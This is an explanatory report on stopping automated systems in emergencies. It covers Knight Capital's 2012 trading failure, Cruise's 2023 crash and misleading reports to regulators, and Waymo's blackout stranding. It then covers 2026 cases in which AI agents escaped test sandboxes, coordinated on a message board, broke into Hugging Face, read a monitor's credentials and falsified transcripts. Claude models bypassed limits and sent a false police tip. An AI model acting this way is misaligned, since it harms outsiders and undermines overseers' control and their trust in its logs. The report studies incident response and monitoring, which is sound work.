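Stock trading and driverless taxis offer some of the best-documented cases of people trying to stop an automated system in an emergency. Both fields have run fast systems among the public for years, and investigators have reconstructed some of their accidents minute by minute. Of the systems described below, only the cars relied on machine learning. The trading failure doesn't show how a machine learning model goes wrong, but it is relevant because the operators had to stop a fast system they did not yet understand.

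### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, a conventional program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement with the US securities regulator, reports that the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and lost over $460 million on them.

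The fault could be traced to particular pieces of code, unlike a fault in a model's weights. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. When flagged orders reached the server the technician had missed, they started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. No second technician had checked the installation, and no written procedure required it.

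Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". That left almost an hour and a half to act before trading began at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the router, so exceeding it blocked no orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limit or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. (Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the router.)

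Staff had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so incoming orders began to trigger it there too.

The rollback was a reasonable guess, since the newest change is often to blame. But the old code was dangerous when it processed the new orders, which carried the reused flag. An operator takes a similar risk by restoring an earlier model while keeping newer instructions, tools or data. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the wrong guess would not have added to its losses.

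Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Kill functions in trading rules

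The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls that stopped orders exceeding preset capital limits, to review those controls regularly, and to have the chief executive certify them every year. Knight's review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the certificate Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

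The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, whether or not the algorithm uses machine learning. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

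The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that staff can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone. Knight's staff could not do this quickly because the account where positions were accumulating held positions from several sources.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, was asked whether a firm must link all its systems so that a single button cancels everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) describes the duty by its result. The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders at any or all venues.

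Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight by itself. Millions of its orders had already become trades, which a kill function does not reverse, and the router would have kept sending new ones. To stop new orders, Article 15 of the same regulation requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A limit like this would probably have stopped Knight's router early, before anyone understood the fault.

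Firms must test these controls as part of a yearly self-assessment and validation under Article 9. The stress tests in Article 10 use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, and the kill function must work under that load. This requirement is sensible because a runaway algorithm creates heavy traffic, and Knight's monitoring tool fell behind in those conditions. The load test does not show whether a person would decide to use the kill function in time.

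Trading venues also need a kill function. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from deleting them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The venue's control still works if the member's computers freeze, because it does not run on them.

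### The Cruise crash, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

The most detailed public evidence is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' separate timelines into one.

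| Time after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | The car detects a wheel problem and begins to stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest after about 20 feet (6 metres) |
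| 2 minutes | A bystander's emergency call reaches dispatchers |
| 8 minutes | Emergency crews ask the remote staff to keep the car still |
| 20 minutes | Cruise grades the accident as a minor collision |
| 2 hours | Cruise raises it to the highest grade |
| 6.3 hours | An engineer tells the response team about the dragging |

Before the impact, a deep-learning model predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. The planning software checked whether either path would cross the driverless car's, but not whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. Exponent calculated that the driverless car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact, though a human driver would probably have hit her too.

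The dragging came from a response that Cruise's designers had programmed. After a collision, the car was supposed to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Depending on the collision, it was supposed to either make an immediate emergency stop or pull over to the edge of the road. The collision detector misjudged the pedestrian's position and registered a side impact, so the car pulled over. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong.

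Pulling over is a good safe state after a scraped door because it takes the car out of traffic, but any movement does harm when a person is underneath. The car did not detect her even at the end, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. It stopped because her body held back a wheel and the software treated the resulting slip as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

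The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, could not prevent the pullover because the car paused for only a twentieth of a second. They connected quickly, and one later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for the staff's approval before moving again, and suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have led Cruise to design the car to move at once.

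The human response was slow for other reasons. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. The remote staff had seen a person run over but described the accident as minor, so the response team graded it as minor. Cruise had a playbook for its most serious accidents, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that the team abandoned it as "too manually intensive".

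Evidence also reached Cruise's employees slowly. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Cruise told him to bring his phone to its offices instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel. He thought this was meant to protect the victim's privacy. The full video became available at 2:14 a.m., but no employee was notified until 6:28 a.m. Meanwhile, the executives in the virtual "war room" concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact.

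### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise met several authorities that day and planned to play the full video without describing the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The city's transport, police and fire departments saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

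Cruise also sent the video to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that day. But it omitted the dragging from the written report due within a day and from a second report ten days after the accident. California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise then stopped its driverless operations, recalled 950 vehicles and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement announced in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

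Cruise met its reporting deadlines, so the time limits in reporting laws would not have helped here. The regulator needed an accurate account and a prompt correction once the company knew more. On the first day, a short preliminary notice with the words "the car moved after the impact and we are investigating" would have been enough.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025

A car that waits for human approval can do harm as well. Waymo's cars, which also rely on machine learning, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights started failing around noon, and the cars handled the outage for several hours. From about 5 p.m., requests came in faster than the assistants could answer, and cars waiting for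 an answer stayed where they were, some in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Such a system can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If ten assistants each need 20 seconds per request, together they can answer 30 a minute. At 20 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 40 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait ten minutes. Average demand is therefore a poor basis for staffing, because a blackout makes every car request help at once.

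SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that the stranded cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The same surge slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and city officials complained that one response took almost an hour. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes apparently the same data as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The SFCTA figure seems more likely to count stoppages than cars. Since one car can stop several times, the number of cars may be well below 1,500.

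Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. After a fleet is ordered to stop, someone still has to find each car that cannot move and clear it from the road. In this case, the staff who would do this were already overloaded.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. This is mostly fair, although the software was designed to make cars stop and request remote assistance. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

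Waymo now tells its cars about regional outages directly, so that they can cross dark intersections without asking a remote assistant. This removes the queue, but it also removes a human check, and whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often the assistants caught mistakes. Their record is mixed. In Austin in January 2026, a car passed a loading school bus because an assistant gave it a wrong answer. The same month, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, a much better outcome than in the Cruise crash. The NTSB reports that the car braked to a halt in its lane and stayed there, and that a remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed it to the kerb.

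The software update for dark traffic lights did not prevent the next stranding. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of power and blocked the road for hours. No one could fairly expect one software update to prevent both events, but an emergency plan for many immobile cars at once, whatever the reason, would cover blackouts, flat batteries and causes nobody has thought of yet.

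### What case reports can and cannot show

A good case report establishes how a failure happened, so an operator can check its own system for the same mechanism without knowing how common it is. One well-documented accident is also enough to refute a general assumption that a response is safe. The Knight case showed that a rollback is not always safe, and the Cruise case showed the same about pulling over.

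According to the report Cruise published, the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one event, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one such injury in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. That range is too wide to show whether Cruise's cars were more or less dangerous than human drivers.

Accidents with published investigations are also unusual. The SEC wrote an order about Knight because the loss was so large. If another broker's staff read a similar email at 8:05 and disconnected the router, they probably fixed the problem that morning and no regulator heard of it. Case reports therefore overrepresent failed responses, and they cannot show what share of emergencies a stop or a handling procedure resolves.

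The reliability of these accounts also depends on who supplied the evidence. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It did not interview the two remote assistants who had seen the most, because one declined and the other did not reply. Exponent's analysis has many blacked-out passages. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light.

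The timings in the technical analysis come largely from the car's own sensors and are probably more reliable than any account of what people intended. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's staff had meant to mislead regulators. But in November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

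There is no comparable independent reconstruction of the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined at a January 2026 hearing to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline. The city later obtained data on the stoppages, but in March the company still would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or its ratio of remote operators to cars. San Francisco told the state's utilities regulator that the city's own records could not give a comprehensive view either. Without the staffing ratio, outsiders cannot calculate whether the operators would keep up in the next blackout or after an earthquake.

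Estimating frequency requires routine reports on ordinary operation as well as accidents. California collects such reports from robotaxi companies every quarter. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* calculates from them that Waymo had 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 260 collisions in total. That rate can show whether collisions are becoming more common, but not how many a remote assistant could have prevented.

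## Case reports from AI laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Some of the kill-switch bills of 2026 cite the incident. It tested emergency response at both companies. OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had to respond without knowing who or what was attacking it.

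### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no open internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

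ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved and some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 198. They then reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

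METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main source on the scale of the incident. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not cooperate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

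OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained each answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, most of the agents already had the correct answers, and the attack did not improve their scores.

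Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Another paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but a different agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Operators can't treat such hesitation as an approval control, because the go-ahead came from another agent and no person was involved.

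### From the first signs to the full reports

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | Who knew | What they decided | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team at OpenAI | OpenAI reports no decision | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | Unusual scanning inside the research network | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym | The run could continue | Nothing |
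| 4–7 July | An outage of the package server, then signs that agents had administrator rights over it | Responders and the leaders in charge of incident response | To rebuild the server and revoke the agents' credentials | The server, and cyber evaluations until 7 July |
| 13–16 July | An intrusion by an unknown system of AI agents | Hugging Face, then the public | To remove the intruder, replace credentials and publish a notice | The intruder's access |
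| 17 July | Hugging Face's notice | OpenAI, as a customer | To ask whether its own data were affected | Nothing |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's responders | To end the evaluation | Active runs, from 17:37 UTC |
| 20–21 July | Stolen credentials that linked the two incidents | OpenAI and Hugging Face, then the public | To block the evaluation and cut network access | New runs and outgoing connections |
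| 23–29 July | Remaining workloads and copies of the research model | OpenAI | To shut them down and lock the weights away | The research model and models derived from it |
| 26 August | The full findings | The public | To centralise incident response | Nothing further |

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May, nearly eight weeks before anyone ended the evaluation. Agents were already communicating with each other and reaching the internet, the two main elements of the July accident. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant.

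The technical report also says that on-call responders identified an improvised message board on 27 June, eight days before the leaders opened a security incident. By then two groups inside OpenAI had seen it, but neither observation reached the people in charge.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice on 27 June that the run could continue. One likely explanation is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so an alarm about hacking looked like normal behaviour. If so, the operator needed a narrower trigger for stopping the run, such as an agent touching anything other than its assigned target, because agents are expected to attack something during such a test.

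### A repair that lasted less than two days

Responders to the outage followed most of the usual advice. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's developer. They brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed the next day. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were back on the internet, and that afternoon they had a new message board.

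The responders had repaired a compromised server but had not changed the agents' behaviour. The agents still had tasks they could not solve and a shared service they could misuse, so they looked for another way out and found one. Rebuilding the server wiped the first message board as a side effect.

The return to service is the part of OpenAI's response that other operators would benefit most from doing differently. The retailer in the earlier example tests its repaired refund agent on 200 supervised cases before letting it pay refunds again. A similar trial of a few dozen agents, with someone reading their transcripts, might have exposed the problem before OpenAI launched tens of thousands, but it might also have missed it, because only a small share of the agents ever used the message board.

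On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face published its notice, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems while agents in a separate run were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The alert was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, but it finally led responders to begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

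In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. There is no sign that they used those credentials to stop the tool from detecting their activity, but a monitor is not very independent of agents that can get its credentials.

By 19 July the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about six days. METR's investigators found that the agents' activity peaked on 11 July and fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face was also removing the intruder. No decision by OpenAI ended the attack, and a faster response on 19 July would have protected OpenAI's systems but not Hugging Face's.

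Shutting everything down took another ten days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that its staff had since found. A laboratory may have many saved versions of a model running in different experiments, so a report that all of them are shut down is only as reliable as the laboratory's list of versions. Zhu and Wang would presumably have classed the result on 23 July as indeterminate.

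### How Hugging Face responded without knowing the source

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same events from the target's perspective. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security signals, flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the weaknesses the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

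The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days after the agents first ran commands on its servers. In its notice, it said that it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The EU's AI Act allows incomplete first reports of this kind.

Publishing the notice early also made it easier to find the source. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders came across Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Because of the notice, they had good reason to suspect a connection and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server.

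Hugging Face was surprised when the commercial language models its analysts first tried refused to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. Using its own hardware also let the company avoid sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

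Hugging Face recommends choosing and vetting such a model before an accident. The company has a commercial interest in this advice because it hosts open-weight models, but any operator can check the claim in an afternoon by giving its usual model old attack logs. Most handling procedures include a fallback for the service, but far fewer people will have considered one for the responders' own tools.

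Hugging Face has also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, which suggests that its earlier alerting was slower on weekends.

### Safeguards missing from internal tests

When customers use OpenAI's models, classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, a system prompt includes instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional "auto-review" mode has a second model check risky actions before they happen. The agents in ExploitGym had none of these protections because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, and refusals would have hidden how well they could hack.

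That reasoning justifies removing the classifiers, but not running without a passive monitor. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and alerted a person would not affect the measurement unless someone decided to stop the run. OpenAI already had such monitoring but had concentrated it on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads.

After the accident, OpenAI tested how much the missing protections would have helped. The production system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

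These figures probably overstate how well the safeguards work. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the accident, specifically for the kinds of behaviour involved, so catching this accident is an easy test. A new kind of misbehaviour would be harder to catch. An earlier warning helps only if the person who receives it acts on it. Responders received the 27 June alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

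OpenAI describes the accident in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its technical report calls it an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The summary calls it a "warning shot" for the world. The second reading fits OpenAI's own timeline better because, although an attack by 700 agents was rare, the behaviour behind it was not unusual. Agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and on 26 May agents in an unrelated workload had reached Hugging Face's site and used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository there.

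### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

They report several limits on their findings:

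- The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
- A small share of the relevant messages and activity was missing from their data.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
- METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

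METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff worried a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators rarely admit this, and the admission makes the report more credible, but its tone is probably still gentler than it would otherwise have been.

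The investigation's biggest limit as a source on emergency response is its scope. It mainly covered the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. It did not cover OpenAI's response, OpenAI's planned changes, the earlier incidents during training or the events of 19 July. METR independently confirms how many agents attacked Hugging Face and how they organised themselves, but the public depends on OpenAI to learn who at the company knew what in May and June.

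The two reports also differ on whether the records are reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings could both be true if they refer to different records, but neither report makes clear whether they do. An operator that may have to reconstruct an accident would be wise to keep a second log that the agent cannot write to.

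Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed. The most important omission for anyone writing a handling procedure is an explanation for the decision on 27 June. The AI news site The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, in which investigators could search training data for similar incidents and ideally retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would help explain why agents misbehave, but finding out why people did not stop them requires evidence such as interviews and internal messages, which Quinn Emanuel had in the Cruise case.

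### OpenAI's changes to incident response

OpenAI concluded that agent misbehaviour does not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. It is therefore adding a protocol for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan.

The protocol will define which behaviours require escalation and how to respond at each severity level. It will also set out how automated alerts and employees' observations reach the right people, so that a team that sees what the internal team saw in late May should know whom to tell. It will specify which teams must take part and who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

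The new time limits are more specific than anything in the laws and standards described earlier. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This last rule is probably the most valuable change because it makes pausing the default. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought a stop was necessary. Under the new rule, it would have paused unless somebody could show that the alert was false. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, some two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Pausing a test by mistake wastes some computing time and inconveniences a few researchers, so the rule does little harm in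 a laboratory.

Much of this was unfinished when OpenAI published its plan. The company had restricted network access for research, locked away the research model's weights, and delayed its most advanced training runs. It was still extending its monitoring to training and evaluations, and was still developing the severity framework, a tool for halting evaluations across the company, and a mechanism that would end a run automatically if nobody answered the page.

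Without the automatic mechanism, the 30-minute rule would depend on a person being awake and willing to act. OpenAI was still reviewing why its staff had not acted on the early signals, so it may have to revise the protocol once the review is finished.

### Anthropic looks back through its transcripts

Anthropic found its own accidents by searching old records. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

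The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Staff discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and found the fourth incident in the missed transcripts. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and it came to light partly because an outside organisation needed the data. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, first for signs of internet access and then by having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

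In August, Anthropic also described a way to intervene much earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a classifier now detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person, who decides what to do next.

### The false police tip

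Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

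On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

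The police knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this delay was a large part of the police department's complaint. In its statement, the department reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

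Anthropic takes a milder view, describing the cases it has found so far as having had minimal real-world impact and as much less serious than the four earlier break-ins. It says that in most of them, Claude persisted by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely.

Both sides have a point. The tip did no known damage, but that was because of the police site's spam filter, and Anthropic had no part in it. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead while the company that could have corrected it was unaware. This would probably count as a hazard rather than an incident under Perset and Aranda's definitions, but Anthropic published it anyway.

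Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge most of the cases. The police tip is an exception because the department gave its own account, which expressed considerably more concern than Anthropic's.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. This is blunt containment, and a company that tests agents only on copies of websites will learn less about how they behave on real ones.

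### Comparing the response times

| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Claude's break-in of January | Claude's false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action against an outsider | 11–13 July | January | 18 July |
| Until the developer knew | 9 days | About 7 months | Up to 81 days |
| Until the developer stopped it | 5 hours 34 minutes from the alarm of 19 July to the first stops; 10 more days to the last known version | Already over | Already over |
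| Until the developer told those affected | 9 days | 7 to 8 months | 81 days |
| Until the developer told the public | 10 days | About 8 months | 83 days |

OpenAI did better on every comparable measure, but the comparison is too favorable to it because hundreds of agents attacking a company leave far more traces than one web form, and Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Counting from the sighting in late May, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to end the evaluation, but it told Hugging Face about the connection on the same day it found it.

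Very little of the delay in any of the three cases came from stopping the systems. About 193 hours passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the first stops, and only 3 per cent of that time came after the alarm. Claude had finished both of its actions long before anyone at Anthropic knew about them. A faster kill switch would have made almost no difference to the outsiders affected, but earlier notice could have let them replace credentials or discard a false tip.

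Anthropic's new classifier could detect and stop an incident within moments, but only if it recognises the behaviour. It checks for escapes and unexpected internet access. Claude had permission to use the web when it filled in the police form, so the classifier might well have let the tip through.

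## What incident records and company surveys show

Investigators have reconstructed only a few AI accidents hour by hour. Public databases list thousands more, usually with little beyond a summary and links to news articles. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,705 entries from three of these databases to study what organisations and others do after an accident: 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. The entries cover chatbots, recommender systems and driverless cars.

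### How often operators restrict a system

The researchers took the first news article linked to each entry. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, listed the actions anyone took in response to the incident. It found such actions in 6,902 articles, but a formatting error removed nine, leaving 6,893 records. The model then gave each record up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response.

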